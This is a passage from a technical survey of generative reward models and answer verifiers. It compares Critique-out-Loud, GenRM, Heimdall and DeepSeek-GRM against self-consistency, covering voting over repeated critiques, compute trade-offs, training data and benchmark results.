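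In the notation of the previous section, the sampling error E is small, so averaging can remove little error. Suppose the shared error B is 1.0 as before, but E is 0.3 instead of 1.5. The typical error is then √(1.00 + 0.09) = 1.04 points with one vote and √(1.00 + 0.01) = 1.01 with eight. In the earlier example, eight votes reduced the typical error from 1.80 to 1.13.

Results from sampling a single critique support this diagnosis. Replacing the greedy critique with a sampled one lowered Critique-out-Loud's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for DeepSeek-GRM. If the score depended strongly on the critique's wording or content, random changes to the critique should have lowered accuracy more.

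Ties may explain part of the difference in voting gains. They are common among DeepSeek-GRM's whole-number scores, but a reward head produces a number with many decimal places, so voting has almost no ties to break.

Worked examples from Ankner and colleagues suggest why the score might stay the same when the critique changes. One question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but the rejected solution gets −1 because of a sign error. The 70B critic wrote that −1 was correct, and the 8B critic called it the only valid solution. Yet both gave the rejected solution the lower score (0.0046 against 0.0193 at 70B, and −0.0149 against 0.0027 at 8B).

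The reward head also takes the answer itself as input, and it apparently based its score on something other than the critique's verdict. If this happens often, a different critique will not change the score much. Training on self-written critiques may encourage this, because the head learns to rely less on critiques that are unreliable. The same training step would then explain both the accuracy of a single critique and the small gain from voting.

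This is only one question, and the off-policy results show that the head does not ignore critiques altogether. Ankner and colleagues did not score answers with a blank critique or a critique of a different answer. Either test would have shown how much the score depends on the critique.

The effect of voting depends on how much one answer's score varies between critiques, compared with the gap between two answers. The examples can't show this variation because they include only one critique per answer. The tiny size of the scores is not a problem in itself, since multiplying every score by 100 would change neither the ranking nor the effect of voting. The narrowing that Wang and colleagues found after written reasoning is a separate effect, since it concerns the scores a model might give after one particular critique.

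Critique-out-Loud has an average accuracy of only 68.7% in this test, and most of its mistakes recur however many critiques it writes. Low variance would be useful in a critic that made few such mistakes, because one critique would then be enough.

### What later work kept

*MM-RLHF* (2025) applied the design to models that read images as well as text. Its reward model also writes a critique before a separate head gives the score, and it trains on the sum of a critique loss and a Bradley-Terry loss. But the scoring head learns from supplied critiques because, according to the paper, the model's own are too noisy early in training. GPT-4o wrote the supplied critiques by expanding short notes from human annotators. Ankner and colleagues deal with the noise by fine-tuning the model to write critiques before they add the head. *MM-RLHF* does not use repeated sampling, and describes using multiple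 samples to increase confidence as a different goal from its own.

This version of the design did badly in a controlled comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained several kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. The accuracies were as follows:

| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
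|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| Critique, then reward head | 60.4% | 62.8% |

The critic scored much higher on safety and bias (78.5% against 42.9%) and slightly higher on coding, but lower in every other category. Zhang and colleagues blame the quality of the critiques, since GPT-4o wrote the training examples, whereas *MM-RLHF* had human annotations to build on. If they also followed *MM-RLHF* in training the head on supplied critiques, the mismatch that Ankner and colleagues identified could partly explain the lower scores. Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar design for their own reward model, partly because it needs less compute during reinforcement learning.

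In DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues kept the sampled critique and the separate score for each answer but dropped the reward head, so the score can change whenever the critique does.

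## Generative verifiers: averaged yes-or-no verdicts, and the choice between more critiques and more answers

At about the same time as Ankner and colleagues built Critique-out-Loud, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced GenRM, a critic with no reward head, in *Generative Verifiers*. GenRM checks an answer step by step and then states whether it is correct. The answer's score is the probability of the word "Yes" in that verdict, averaged over many checks. GenRM picked correct answers to mathematics problems more often than a scalar reward model did. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) objected in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that the checks use a lot of compute, and that on most compute budgets it is better to generate more answers and take the most common one.

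### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest version of GenRM scores an answer without writing a critique. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to read a question *x*, an answer *y* and the prompt *I*, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This version performed about as well as a scalar reward model, or slightly better.

The version that matters here, GenRM-CoT, first writes a check *v* that goes through the answer and marks each step as right or wrong. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out step by step.) The probability of "Yes" then depends on the check as well as the answer. With K sampled checks, and leaving out the fixed instruction that starts each one, the score is

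r(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I).

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The difference shows in an invented example with four checks of each of two answers to the question about 91:

| Answer | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Mean | "Yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "91 is prime" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3 of 4 |
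| "91 is 7 times 13" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 3 of 4 |

Counting verdicts leaves the two answers tied, while the mean picks the right one. After writing out its reasoning, a critic usually gives one verdict a probability near 1, so the mean is close to the share of checks that end in "Yes". Singhi and colleagues found that counting also works well.

A worked example in *Generative Verifiers* shows how much checks of the same answer can differ. The question asks what percentage of her working time a songwriter spent on editing, and the answer gives 12% instead of 20% because it fails to convert 90 minutes into hours. A scalar reward model scored this answer 0.84, and GenRM-CoT scored it 0.25. If nearly every check gave a probability close to 0 or 1, about eight of the 32 checks accepted the wrong answer, and a single check would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

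### Training data

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM-CoT only on checks that reach the right verdict. A program wrote the checks for two word puzzles: joining the last letters of several words, and sorting words alphabetically. The researchers trained the critic on lists of two to four words and tested it on longer lists of five or six. After removing duplicates, they had about 50,000 training examples for the first puzzle and 100,000 for the second.

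No program can write such checks for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, so Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model. They had it generate 50 answers to each of about 7,200 training problems, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers per problem. When Gemini checked an answer, they also gave it another answer that reached the correct result, which made errors easier to find. GenRM-CoT was never given this second answer. The researchers then discarded the checks with wrong verdicts. This filter alone would have kept many poor checks, since a guess is right half the time. The critics were Google's Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. They were also trained to write correct answers, which improved their checking on every task.

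This filter may explain why repeated checks help GenRM-CoT more than they helped Critique-out-Loud. In GenRM-CoT's training data, "Yes" always follows a check that approves the answer and "No" always follows one that finds a mistake, so the model learns to base its verdict on the check. The critiques used to train Critique-out-Loud's reward head were not filtered this way, so training did less to make the head rely on them. No experiment has compared the two designs on the same data, so this explanation is a conjecture.

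### Best-of-N results

Zhang and colleagues report these success rates, with 32 checks of each answer:

| Task | Single answer | Best-of-N with GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28% | 44.6% |
| Abstract algebra (exam questions) | 37.9% | 53.5% |

The critic for the last two rows had trained only on GSM8K, so it was checking much harder mathematics than it had practised on.

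All four gains are measured against a single answer, so they include the benefit of choosing among several. On abstract algebra, a scalar reward model choosing among 32 answers reached 50.0%, a gain of 12.1 points compared with GenRM-CoT's 15.6. GenRM-CoT's lead over the scalar model was 3.1 points on college mathematics, 1.3 on high-school mathematics and 0.5 on elementary mathematics. Its lead grew with the difficulty of the questions, but most of the improvement in these exams came from choosing among several answers by any reasonable method.

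Using 32 checks also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from writing a check and how much from repeating it. Zhang and colleagues separate the two on GSM8K, where two votes were enough to beat a single greedy check at all three model sizes, and more votes improved performance further. They plot this gain but don't state its size. On college mathematics, a single check beat the scalar reward model.

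Larger critics did better on MATH, and GenRM-CoT beat the scalar reward model at each size. But the 9-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation of Gemma than the other two, so size was not the only difference. Training mattered more than size, since on GSM8K fine-tuned critics of every size beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that wrote the same number of checks without special training.

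### The cost of checking

On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the scalar reward model's best-of-32 result with five answers, 6.4 times fewer. However, it needed 160 written checks to score those five answers, while the scalar model scores answers without writing any checks.

Singhi and colleagues compared GenRM with an even simpler method called self-consistency, which generates many answers and takes the most common final result. It needs no critic, though it works only when a program can tell whether two answers reached the same result. Running a model with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token. Suppose the same model generates S answers of T tokens each and then checks each answer V times, with λT tokens per check. The total is 2PT × S(1 + λV) operations. Dropping the constant leaves

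C = S(1 + λV),

which measures compute in units of one generated answer. Self-consistency has V = 0, so its cost is simply S. For their fine-tuned critics Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2, because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for an answer. Sixteen answers with 32 checks each then cost 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, for which self-consistency could generate 1,040 answers. The formula leaves out the cost of training the critic.

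In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered 128 MATH problems up to 256 times each, and a fine-tuned copy of it checked each answer up to 32 times. With 32 checks per answer, the critic matched self-consistency using a quarter of the answers, but by the formula this takes 65/4, or about 16, times as much compute. Singhi and colleagues then plotted success against total compute for each number of checks. The critic needed 8 times the compute of self-consistency to match it, and 128 times the compute to improve on self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

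These multiples give approximate budgets if both are measured from 128 answers, around where self-consistency stopped improving. The crossover would then lie at about 1,000 units per question. The 3.8% gain would belong to the largest setting in the experiment, 256 answers with 32 checks each, which uses 256 × 65 = 16,640 units, or 130 times the compute for 128 answers. Self-consistency makes better use of compute below the crossover, but above it more answers no longer improve self-consistency, so checking them is the only way left to use the extra compute.

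Singhi and colleagues found the same order in every model and task they tried, but the multiples vary a lot:

| Model and task | Compute to match self-consistency | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
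| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a competition for strong school students with 30 problems a year, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. The first three rows use fine-tuned critics, and the last three use models that Singhi and colleagues only prompted to check answers. The smaller gains rest on very few problems. A gain of 2.5% is fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions they used, and less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Averaging over many random subsets of the answers makes such fractions possible, but it does not make the result more likely to hold for other questions.

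### How many answers and how many checks

Above the crossover, a developer still has to divide the compute between answers and checks. With too few answers, none of them may be correct, and with too few checks the critic may miss the correct one. Singhi and colleagues looked for the best division at each budget, using up to 128 answers and 128 checks per answer, and fitted power laws to the results. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH,

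S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the exponents for answers and checks were 0.75 and 0.32, and for Llama-3.3-70B they were 0.69 and 0.43. Singhi and colleagues summarise this as a rule that answers should grow 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks. The rule compares the exponents, not the numbers of answers and checks. It gives no starting point, so a developer has to find one by experiment.

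A better critic makes checking worthwhile at lower compute budgets. On MATH, the fine-tuned critic reached the same success rate as the same model with only a prompt using up to 16 times less compute, even though its checks could be twice as long. Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 checks per answer for good results, and suspect that single checks are unreliable. If a better critic did as well with four checks, the compute needed to generate and check one answer at λ = 2 would fall from 65 units to 9.

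Checking helps more on harder problems. At large budgets, the critic's improvement over self-consistency reached 30% on the hardest level of MATH problems but was much smaller on the easiest. On AIME 2024, which is harder still, the critic almost doubled the success rate. But the crossover came later on AIME, where the critic needed 16 times the compute of self-consistency, compared with 8 times on MATH. The critic was trained only on MATH problems, so its checks of AIME answers may have been less accurate.

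### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used far larger budgets than these. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, generated 200 answers to each question and checked each one 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Each answer's score was its share of favourable verdicts. If the top answers scored within 5 percentage points of one another but reached different results, the model also compared each pair of them 100 times.

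The table shows the number of questions solved. In the row marked "Flash", the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash did the checking:

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Self-consistency, 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-consistency, 1,000 answers | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checks, Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
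| Checks, Pro, without paired comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks, Pro, with paired comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Some of the gains came from the paired comparisons, so they can't all be credited to the pointwise checks. Without the comparisons, the checks did slightly worse than self-consistency on MATH and provided only seven of the 17 extra questions solved on LiveBench Math. The top three answers to a MATH question had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores did little to separate them. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, the checks alone provided 19 of the 22 extra questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME results cover only 15 questions.

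On one AIME problem, a critic could identify a correct answer that self-consistency would miss. Only one of the 200 answers gave the correct result, 601, while 124 gave a wrong result, 1. Generating more answers would only make self-consistency more certain to choose the wrong one. The critic judged the correct answer favourably in 98% of checks, compared with 36% for the most common wrong result and 76% for the best-scoring wrong result.

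Zhao and colleagues also found that generating more answers made the critic's choices more accurate, even though a larger set contains more wrong answers that it might mistake for correct ones. They measured accuracy only on questions that had at least one correct answer and that self-consistency had not already solved. Their explanation is that a larger set is more likely to include a correct answer that is also clearly argued, and such an answer passes more checks. If so, extra answers raise both the chance that the set contains a correct answer and the chance that the critic picks one, which supports the advice to increase answers faster than checks.

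One check on an AIME question takes about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks take about 130 million tokens and cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time.

### Heimdall: a critic trained to reason at length

Shi and Jin (2025) at ByteDance trained a critic, Heimdall, instead of prompting a general one. Heimdall reasons at length about an answer and ends with a verdict of 1 or 0. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For most problems, the training data included both correct and incorrect answers. Shi and Jin removed problems that the answering model had always or never solved, because a critic could get these right by judging how hard the problem looked, without reading the answer closely. Accuracy was lower when they kept those problems in.

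Training raised the accuracy of a single check on AIME 2024 from 62.5% to 94.5%, and voting over 64 checks raised it to 97.5%, removing more than half of the remaining errors. On AIME 2025, accuracy levelled off at 96.0%. This is the fairer estimate because Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose the final version of the critic. They attribute the errors that remain to the critic's own biases, which its checks share.

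To select an answer, Shi and Jin group the answers by their final result and choose the result with the highest value of

r − α ln(NM)/(nM + 1),

where r is the average verdict over all checks of answers with that result, n is the number of such answers, N is the total number of answers and M is the number of checks per answer. The second term lowers the score of results that the critic has checked only a few times. The constant α sets the size of this penalty, and they use 0.1. Suppose there are 64 answers. With one check per answer, a result that appears once loses 0.1 × 4.16/2 = 0.21, while a result that appears 30 times loses 0.01. With 16 checks per answer, the losses shrink to 0.04 and 0.001. A rare result can therefore win, but only after enough favourable checks. Shi and Jin call the method Pessimistic Verification.

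The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which solves 54.2% of AIME 2025 problems with a single answer. Self-consistency levelled off at 70%. With 256 answers per problem and 64 checks of each answer, Pessimistic Verification reached 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems. For 28 problems, at least one of the 256 answers was correct. Four problems had exactly one correct answer among the 256, and Heimdall found it for one of them. The three it missed require spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin say Heimdall's base model is not good at.

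### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each paper holds fixed. Zhao and colleagues compare 200 answers checked 50 times each with 200 unchecked answers. Even if each check took only as much compute as an answer, the first method would use 51 times as much in total. Their results suggest that the extra compute would not have helped self-consistency, which did no better on AIME with 10,000 answers than with 50. They worked at compute budgets well above the crossover, where Singhi and colleagues also find that checking does better.

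The Flash row in the table comes closer to an equal-compute comparison. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this method uses about as much compute as generating 500 answers with the larger model. Compared with self-consistency over 1,000 answers, which uses twice as much, it solved four fewer MATH questions and one fewer on LiveBench Math, but 11 more on LiveBench Reasoning and four more on AIME. Even in this comparison, which method did better depended on the task.

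The benefit of checking depends on the critic and the problems as well as the amount of compute. Heimdall's 256 answers with 64 checks each use 256 × 65 = 16,640 units of compute if a check uses as much as an answer. The largest setting that Singhi and colleagues ran on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B used the same number of units. Their critic improved on self-consistency by 3.8%, while Heimdall gained 13 points on AIME 2025. Heimdall had a better critic and harder problems, and Singhi and colleagues found that both favour checking. The two groups also agree on how to divide the compute, since Shi and Jin found that the number of answers and the number of checks per answer should both grow, but the number of answers should grow more often.

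The methods also choose the final answer differently. Singhi and colleagues' critic picks the single answer with the highest average score and ignores how many other answers reached the same result. Self-consistency uses only that count. Pessimistic Verification uses both, so part of its advantage may come from grouping answers by result. Zhang and colleagues had already combined the two by summing the scores of all answers with the same result. This improved on self-consistency on MATH, but on GSM8K it raised best-of-16 accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%. The fixed-budget comparison might therefore have favoured the critic more if the final choice had also taken into account how often each result appeared.

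However, a combined method can use scalar scores instead of written checks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) combines self-consistency with a scalar model and reports up to 15.3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than with a generative critic at equal compute. Scalar scoring takes so little compute that almost the whole budget can go to generating answers. For problems with short final results, this combination is a stronger alternative to repeated critiques than self-consistency alone.

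### A test from 2026

Iyengar (2026) retested the trade-off in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using public data in which eight language models had judged 100 answers to each question as acceptable or not. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Each vote is the verdict of one of the eight judges, chosen at random. The method accepts an answer if a majority of its votes are favorable, then picks at random among the accepted answers.

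Using nine votes instead of one changed the success rate on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, it raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These comparisons hold the number of answers fixed, so they don't account for the extra compute that more votes require.

A short formula explains the difference. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, T the rate at which the judges accept correct answers and F the rate at which they accept wrong ones. With many answers to a question, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct approaches

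pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Dividing the top and bottom by T shows that, for a given p, only the ratio F/T matters. Extra votes help if they lower this ratio and hurt if they raise it. On MATH-500, nine votes raised T from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised F from 50.7% to 53.4%, so F/T rose slightly, from 0.545 to 0.559. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted. On GPQA, nine votes multiplied T by 1.07 and F by 0.75. Most of the wrong answers there were accepted by only a minority of the judges, so the majority vote usually rejected them.

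Iyengar then fixed the total budget, charged each vote as much as one answer, and measured how far several rules fell short of the best possible division. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units:

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one vote per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine votes per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Growth rates from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
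| Division chosen from a labelled trial | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On GPQA, both a single vote and nine votes per answer lost several points, so the best number lay in between or changed with the budget. The growth rates from Singhi and colleagues worked well on MATH-500 but less well on GPQA. Iyengar had to add a starting point, one vote per answer at the smallest budget, so the result tests an adaptation of their rule and not their original claim. The last row uses Iyengar's own method, SPLIT. For each question in one half of the set, SPLIT takes 32 answers with correct labels and the judges' verdicts, and uses them to estimate how often the judges accept right and wrong answers. It then chooses how to divide the budget between answers and votes for the other half.

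Because the votes in this test come from different models, a single critic might gain less on GPQA than these figures suggest. The method of selection can also matter more than the number of votes. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver, an ensemble of many weak critics, succeeded on 86% to 93% of the questions, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single vote.

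### Uneven numbers of checks

Most of these comparisons give every answer the same number of checks, which wastes compute on answers that are clearly wrong. Zhao and colleagues avoided some of this waste on every set except AIME. They first checked each answer ten times and dropped those with fewer than 20% favourable verdicts. If more than 15 answers reached the same result, they kept only the 15 with the highest scores. The remaining answers then got all 50 checks. This cut the number of tokens by about 70% and the estimated cost per question from $650 to $200. Using Flash for the checks reduced the cost to $12.

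The fixed-budget results of Singhi and colleagues do not include such savings, so they probably overstate how much compute is needed before checking becomes worthwhile. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) extends the idea with a method that decides after each check which answer to examine next and which of its qualities to test, taking into account the compute each test requires. On GSM8K and on artificial data, the method used a shared budget more efficiently than giving every answer the same number of checks. It starts from a fixed set of answers, and the paper describes choosing the number of answers and the number of checks together as an open problem.

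## DeepSeek-GRM: summed scores and a second model that filters critiques

GenRM and Heimdall check answers that are either right or wrong. Much of what people ask language models has no single right answer, so a critic of a cover letter or a travel plan must first decide what makes a good one. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and at Tsinghua University published DeepSeek-GRM, a critic for both kinds of question. It writes its own grading criteria, critiques the answers, scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, and adds up each answer's scores over several critiques. Summing the scores helps less than the published figures first suggest, and using a second model to discard weak critiques helps more.

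### Principles, critique and score

The prompt contains the conversation, the answers and four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The critic then writes further criteria that suit the question, each with a weight. Liu and colleagues call these criteria principles. The critic next writes a critique that analyses the answers under the principles, and finally gives the scores.

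In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM gave the depth of the analogies a weight of 30%, coverage of the material 30%, clarity 20% and appeal 20%. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, in agreement with the label. A program reads only these final scores and does not calculate a weighted average, so the weights matter only to the extent that they influence the scores the critic chooses.

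Before training the critic, Liu and colleagues tested whether such principles help. On the harder chat items of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they kept only the principles from attempts that had ranked the answers correctly. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones. This selection uses the answer key, so some of the improvement comes from knowing the correct answers.

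A cleaner test used principles that DeepSeek-GRM wrote after training, without seeing the answer key. With these principles, GPT-4o scored 78.1%, two points higher than without principles, a difference of about nine of the 456 items.

### First training stage: imitating critiques that ranked correctly

Training starts from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, without instruction tuning. In the first stage, which Liu and colleagues call rejective fine-tuning, the model learns from example critiques. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three critiques with scores for each item in a collection of labelled answers. Liu and colleagues discarded every critique that ranked the answers wrongly. If all three critiques were right, they dropped the item as too easy.

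The larger model rarely found the right ranking on some items, so Liu and colleagues also drew one critique per item with a hint in the prompt that named the best answer. They again kept only the critiques with the right ranking. When the hint names the right answer about 91, the model can write that 91 is not prime without trying to divide it by 7. They noticed such shortcuts in some hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

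The selected critiques came to 186,000 examples, which they mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples. Leaving out parts of this mixture had the following effect on the average of four benchmark scores (RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB):

| Examples in the first stage | Average |
|---|---|
| All | 68.8% |
| Without hinted critiques | 68.0% |
| Without unhinted critiques | 67.4% |
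| Without any critiques | 66.1% |
| Without general instruction examples | 63.3% |

The unhinted critiques helped a little more than the hinted ones, which fits the observation about shortcuts. The general instruction examples helped most, probably because a pretrained model has to learn to follow a prompt before it can use one to grade.

### Second training stage: reinforcement learning

In the second stage, the critic writes four critiques of each item, and a program rewards each one by a simple rule. Let n be the number of answers, Sᵢ the score of answer i, and j the answer that the label names as best. If there is only one answer, let r₁ be its true grade, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The reward is

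+1 if n ≥ 2 and Sⱼ > Sᵢ for every other answer i,

+1 if n = 1 and S₁ = r₁,

−1 otherwise.

Single answers come only from questions with checkable results, and their prompt uses a score of 0 or 1 instead of 1 to 10.

GRPO, the training method, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of the four critiques rank the answers correctly, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct critique then gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training mainly pushes the critic away from the mistake. If all four get the same reward, the item provides no such signal. Liu and colleagues removed many of these items in advance by dropping those that a smaller model ranked correctly in all three attempts.

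A penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from its starting point. With weaker penalties, the critic tended to collapse on some kinds of item, such as ordinary chat in RewardBench and harmlessness in RMB. The two stages together took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8% to 69.9%. It also raised the average of a critic that had seen no example critiques in the first stage, from 66.1% to 68.7%. The critic can apparently learn most of what DeepSeek-V2.5's examples teach it from its own attempts. Critiques became longer mainly on reasoning tasks and slightly shorter on safety items.

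The rule affects voting in two ways. It counts a tie at the top as a mistake, so the critic should learn to avoid ties, which leaves fewer for voting to break. It also gives scores of 6 and 5 the same reward as 10 and 1, so training doesn't teach the critic to make the gap between scores reflect the difference in quality.

### Summing the votes

To vote, Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each critique, sample k critiques at temperature 0.5, and add up each answer's scores:

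total score of answer i = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + ... + Sᵢₖ.

A single critique scores an answer from 1 to 10, so only ten scores are possible. The sum of eight critiques can be any whole number from 8 to 80, which allows 73 different totals, and in general k critiques allow 9k + 1. Liu and colleagues regard this finer scale as one reason why voting helps. But the finer scale helps only if the critiques differ. If all eight give two answers a 7, both answers total 56 and remain tied.

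One of their examples shows three votes on two JavaScript programs that compute a number sequence. The first program adds a superfluous term at every odd position from the third onward, and the second is correct. The scores below are sorted by program, although two of the critiques saw the programs in reverse order:

| Critique | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
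| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 27 |

Critique 1 wrongly reports a mistake in both programs and gives them the same score. The other two critiques identify the real mistake, and the correct program gets the higher total.

A sum, like a mean, lets one critique with a wide gap between its scores outweigh several with narrow gaps. Since the training reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap, we can find out only by experiment whether this helps or hurts.

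The available evidence favours using the scores. Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge on Gemma-2-27B with the same method, but without the data that only a pointwise critic can use. A majority vote over eight of its verdicts was right 67.6% of the time on average, slightly less than its single greedy verdict (67.8%). *PaTaRM* (2025) reports larger gains from averaging than from majority voting for another critic on RewardBench, and the gains from averaging were still clear at eight votes.

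### How much the votes add

The averages for DeepSeek-GRM over the four benchmark scores are as follows. The last two columns give the difference in points from one sampled critique and from one greedy critique:

| Method | Average | Against one sampled critique | Against one greedy critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled critique | 67.9% | 0 | −2.0 |
| One greedy critique | 69.9% | +2.0 | 0 |
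| 8 votes | 70.6% | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| 32 votes | 71.0% | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| 8 critiques, best 4 counted | 72.0% | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| 32 critiques, best 16 counted | 72.8% | +4.9 | +2.9 |

The third column shows the gains that Liu and colleagues report. The last column measures gains against greedy decoding, which is a fairer baseline, and there 32 plain votes add 1.1 points. The other 2.0 points of the reported gain only recover the accuracy that the critic loses by sampling instead of decoding greedily.

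This loss varies widely across the benchmarks. On RMB, one sampled critique scores 64.4%, the greedy critique 69.0% and eight votes 69.5%. RMB therefore accounts for nearly half of the 2.7-point gain over a sampled critique, but very little of the gain over the greedy one. Compared with the greedy critique, 32 votes add 2.5 points on RewardBench but only 0.6 or 0.7 on each of the other three benchmarks. The gain on RewardBench is enough for the critic to match one with 671 billion parameters there.

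In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, writing principles improves the critic by more than two points but hardly changes the gain from voting. A version that writes no principles scores 67.5% with greedy decoding and 68.0% with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points compared with 0.7 for the full critic. This supports a narrower claim than the one Liu and colleagues make, which is that voting succeeds because the principles let each critique look at the answers from a different angle.

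Principles make the votes differ. Hu and colleagues measured a variance of 0.44 in their trained critic's scores, which fell to 0.18 when all the votes on an answer used the same criteria. Changes in the criteria therefore account for about 59% of the variance in the trained critic and 56% in the untrained model.

### A second model that filters the critiques

The meta reward model is a scalar model, also built on Gemma-2-27B. It reads the question, the answers, the principles and the critique, and outputs one number m. It does not grade the answers. Its task is to predict whether the critique ranks them correctly. The label z is 1 if the critique's scores put the best answer strictly first and 0 otherwise, and training minimises

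−z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(m)).

The filter's training critiques come partly from the unhinted samples of the first stage and partly from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that the filter learns from the kind of critique it will later judge. In use, it rates all k critiques, and only the scores from the best-rated half are summed.

In the JavaScript example, the three critiques received −15.8, 1.3 and 1.7. If σ(m) is the predicted probability of a correct ranking, these correspond to practically zero, 79% and 84%. Discarding the first critique lowers the totals from 20 and 27 to 12 and 19, and the correct program still has the higher total.

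Filtering about doubles the compute, roughly measured as parameters times tokens, because reading a critique takes as much arithmetic as writing it. Reading is much faster, though. Eight filtered critiques use about as much compute as 16 plain votes, but they score one point higher than 32 plain votes (72.0% against 71.0%).

The best number of critiques to keep depends on the task. Liu and colleagues tried several numbers out of 32:

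| Critiques counted | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Best 16 | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Best 8 | 64.7% | 69.1% | 72.7% |
| Best 1 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 71.5% |

On the correctness tasks, the single best-rated critique beats the sum of all 32 by 4.8 points. On RMB it scores 4.5 points below the sum and is barely better than a critique picked at random (64.4%). So the filter picks out correct rankings fairly well when answers are checkable, but hardly at all when they differ in helpfulness or harmlessness. Keeping half the critiques is a compromise that works on both, and a developer with only one kind of task could probably do better by using labelled examples to tune how many to keep.

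### What the filter may be adding

The meta reward model sees the answers as well as the critique. It could therefore form its own opinion of which answer is better, as a scalar reward model does, and approve the critiques that agree with it. A comparison with two scalar models that Liu and colleagues trained on largely the same preference data gives this idea some support. One of them scores each answer and the other compares pairs, and the table gives the range of their results:

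| Task | Two scalar models | 8 plain votes | 8 critiques, best 4 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, general chat | 95.5–96.7% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 86.2–86.8% | 80.9% | 85.7% |
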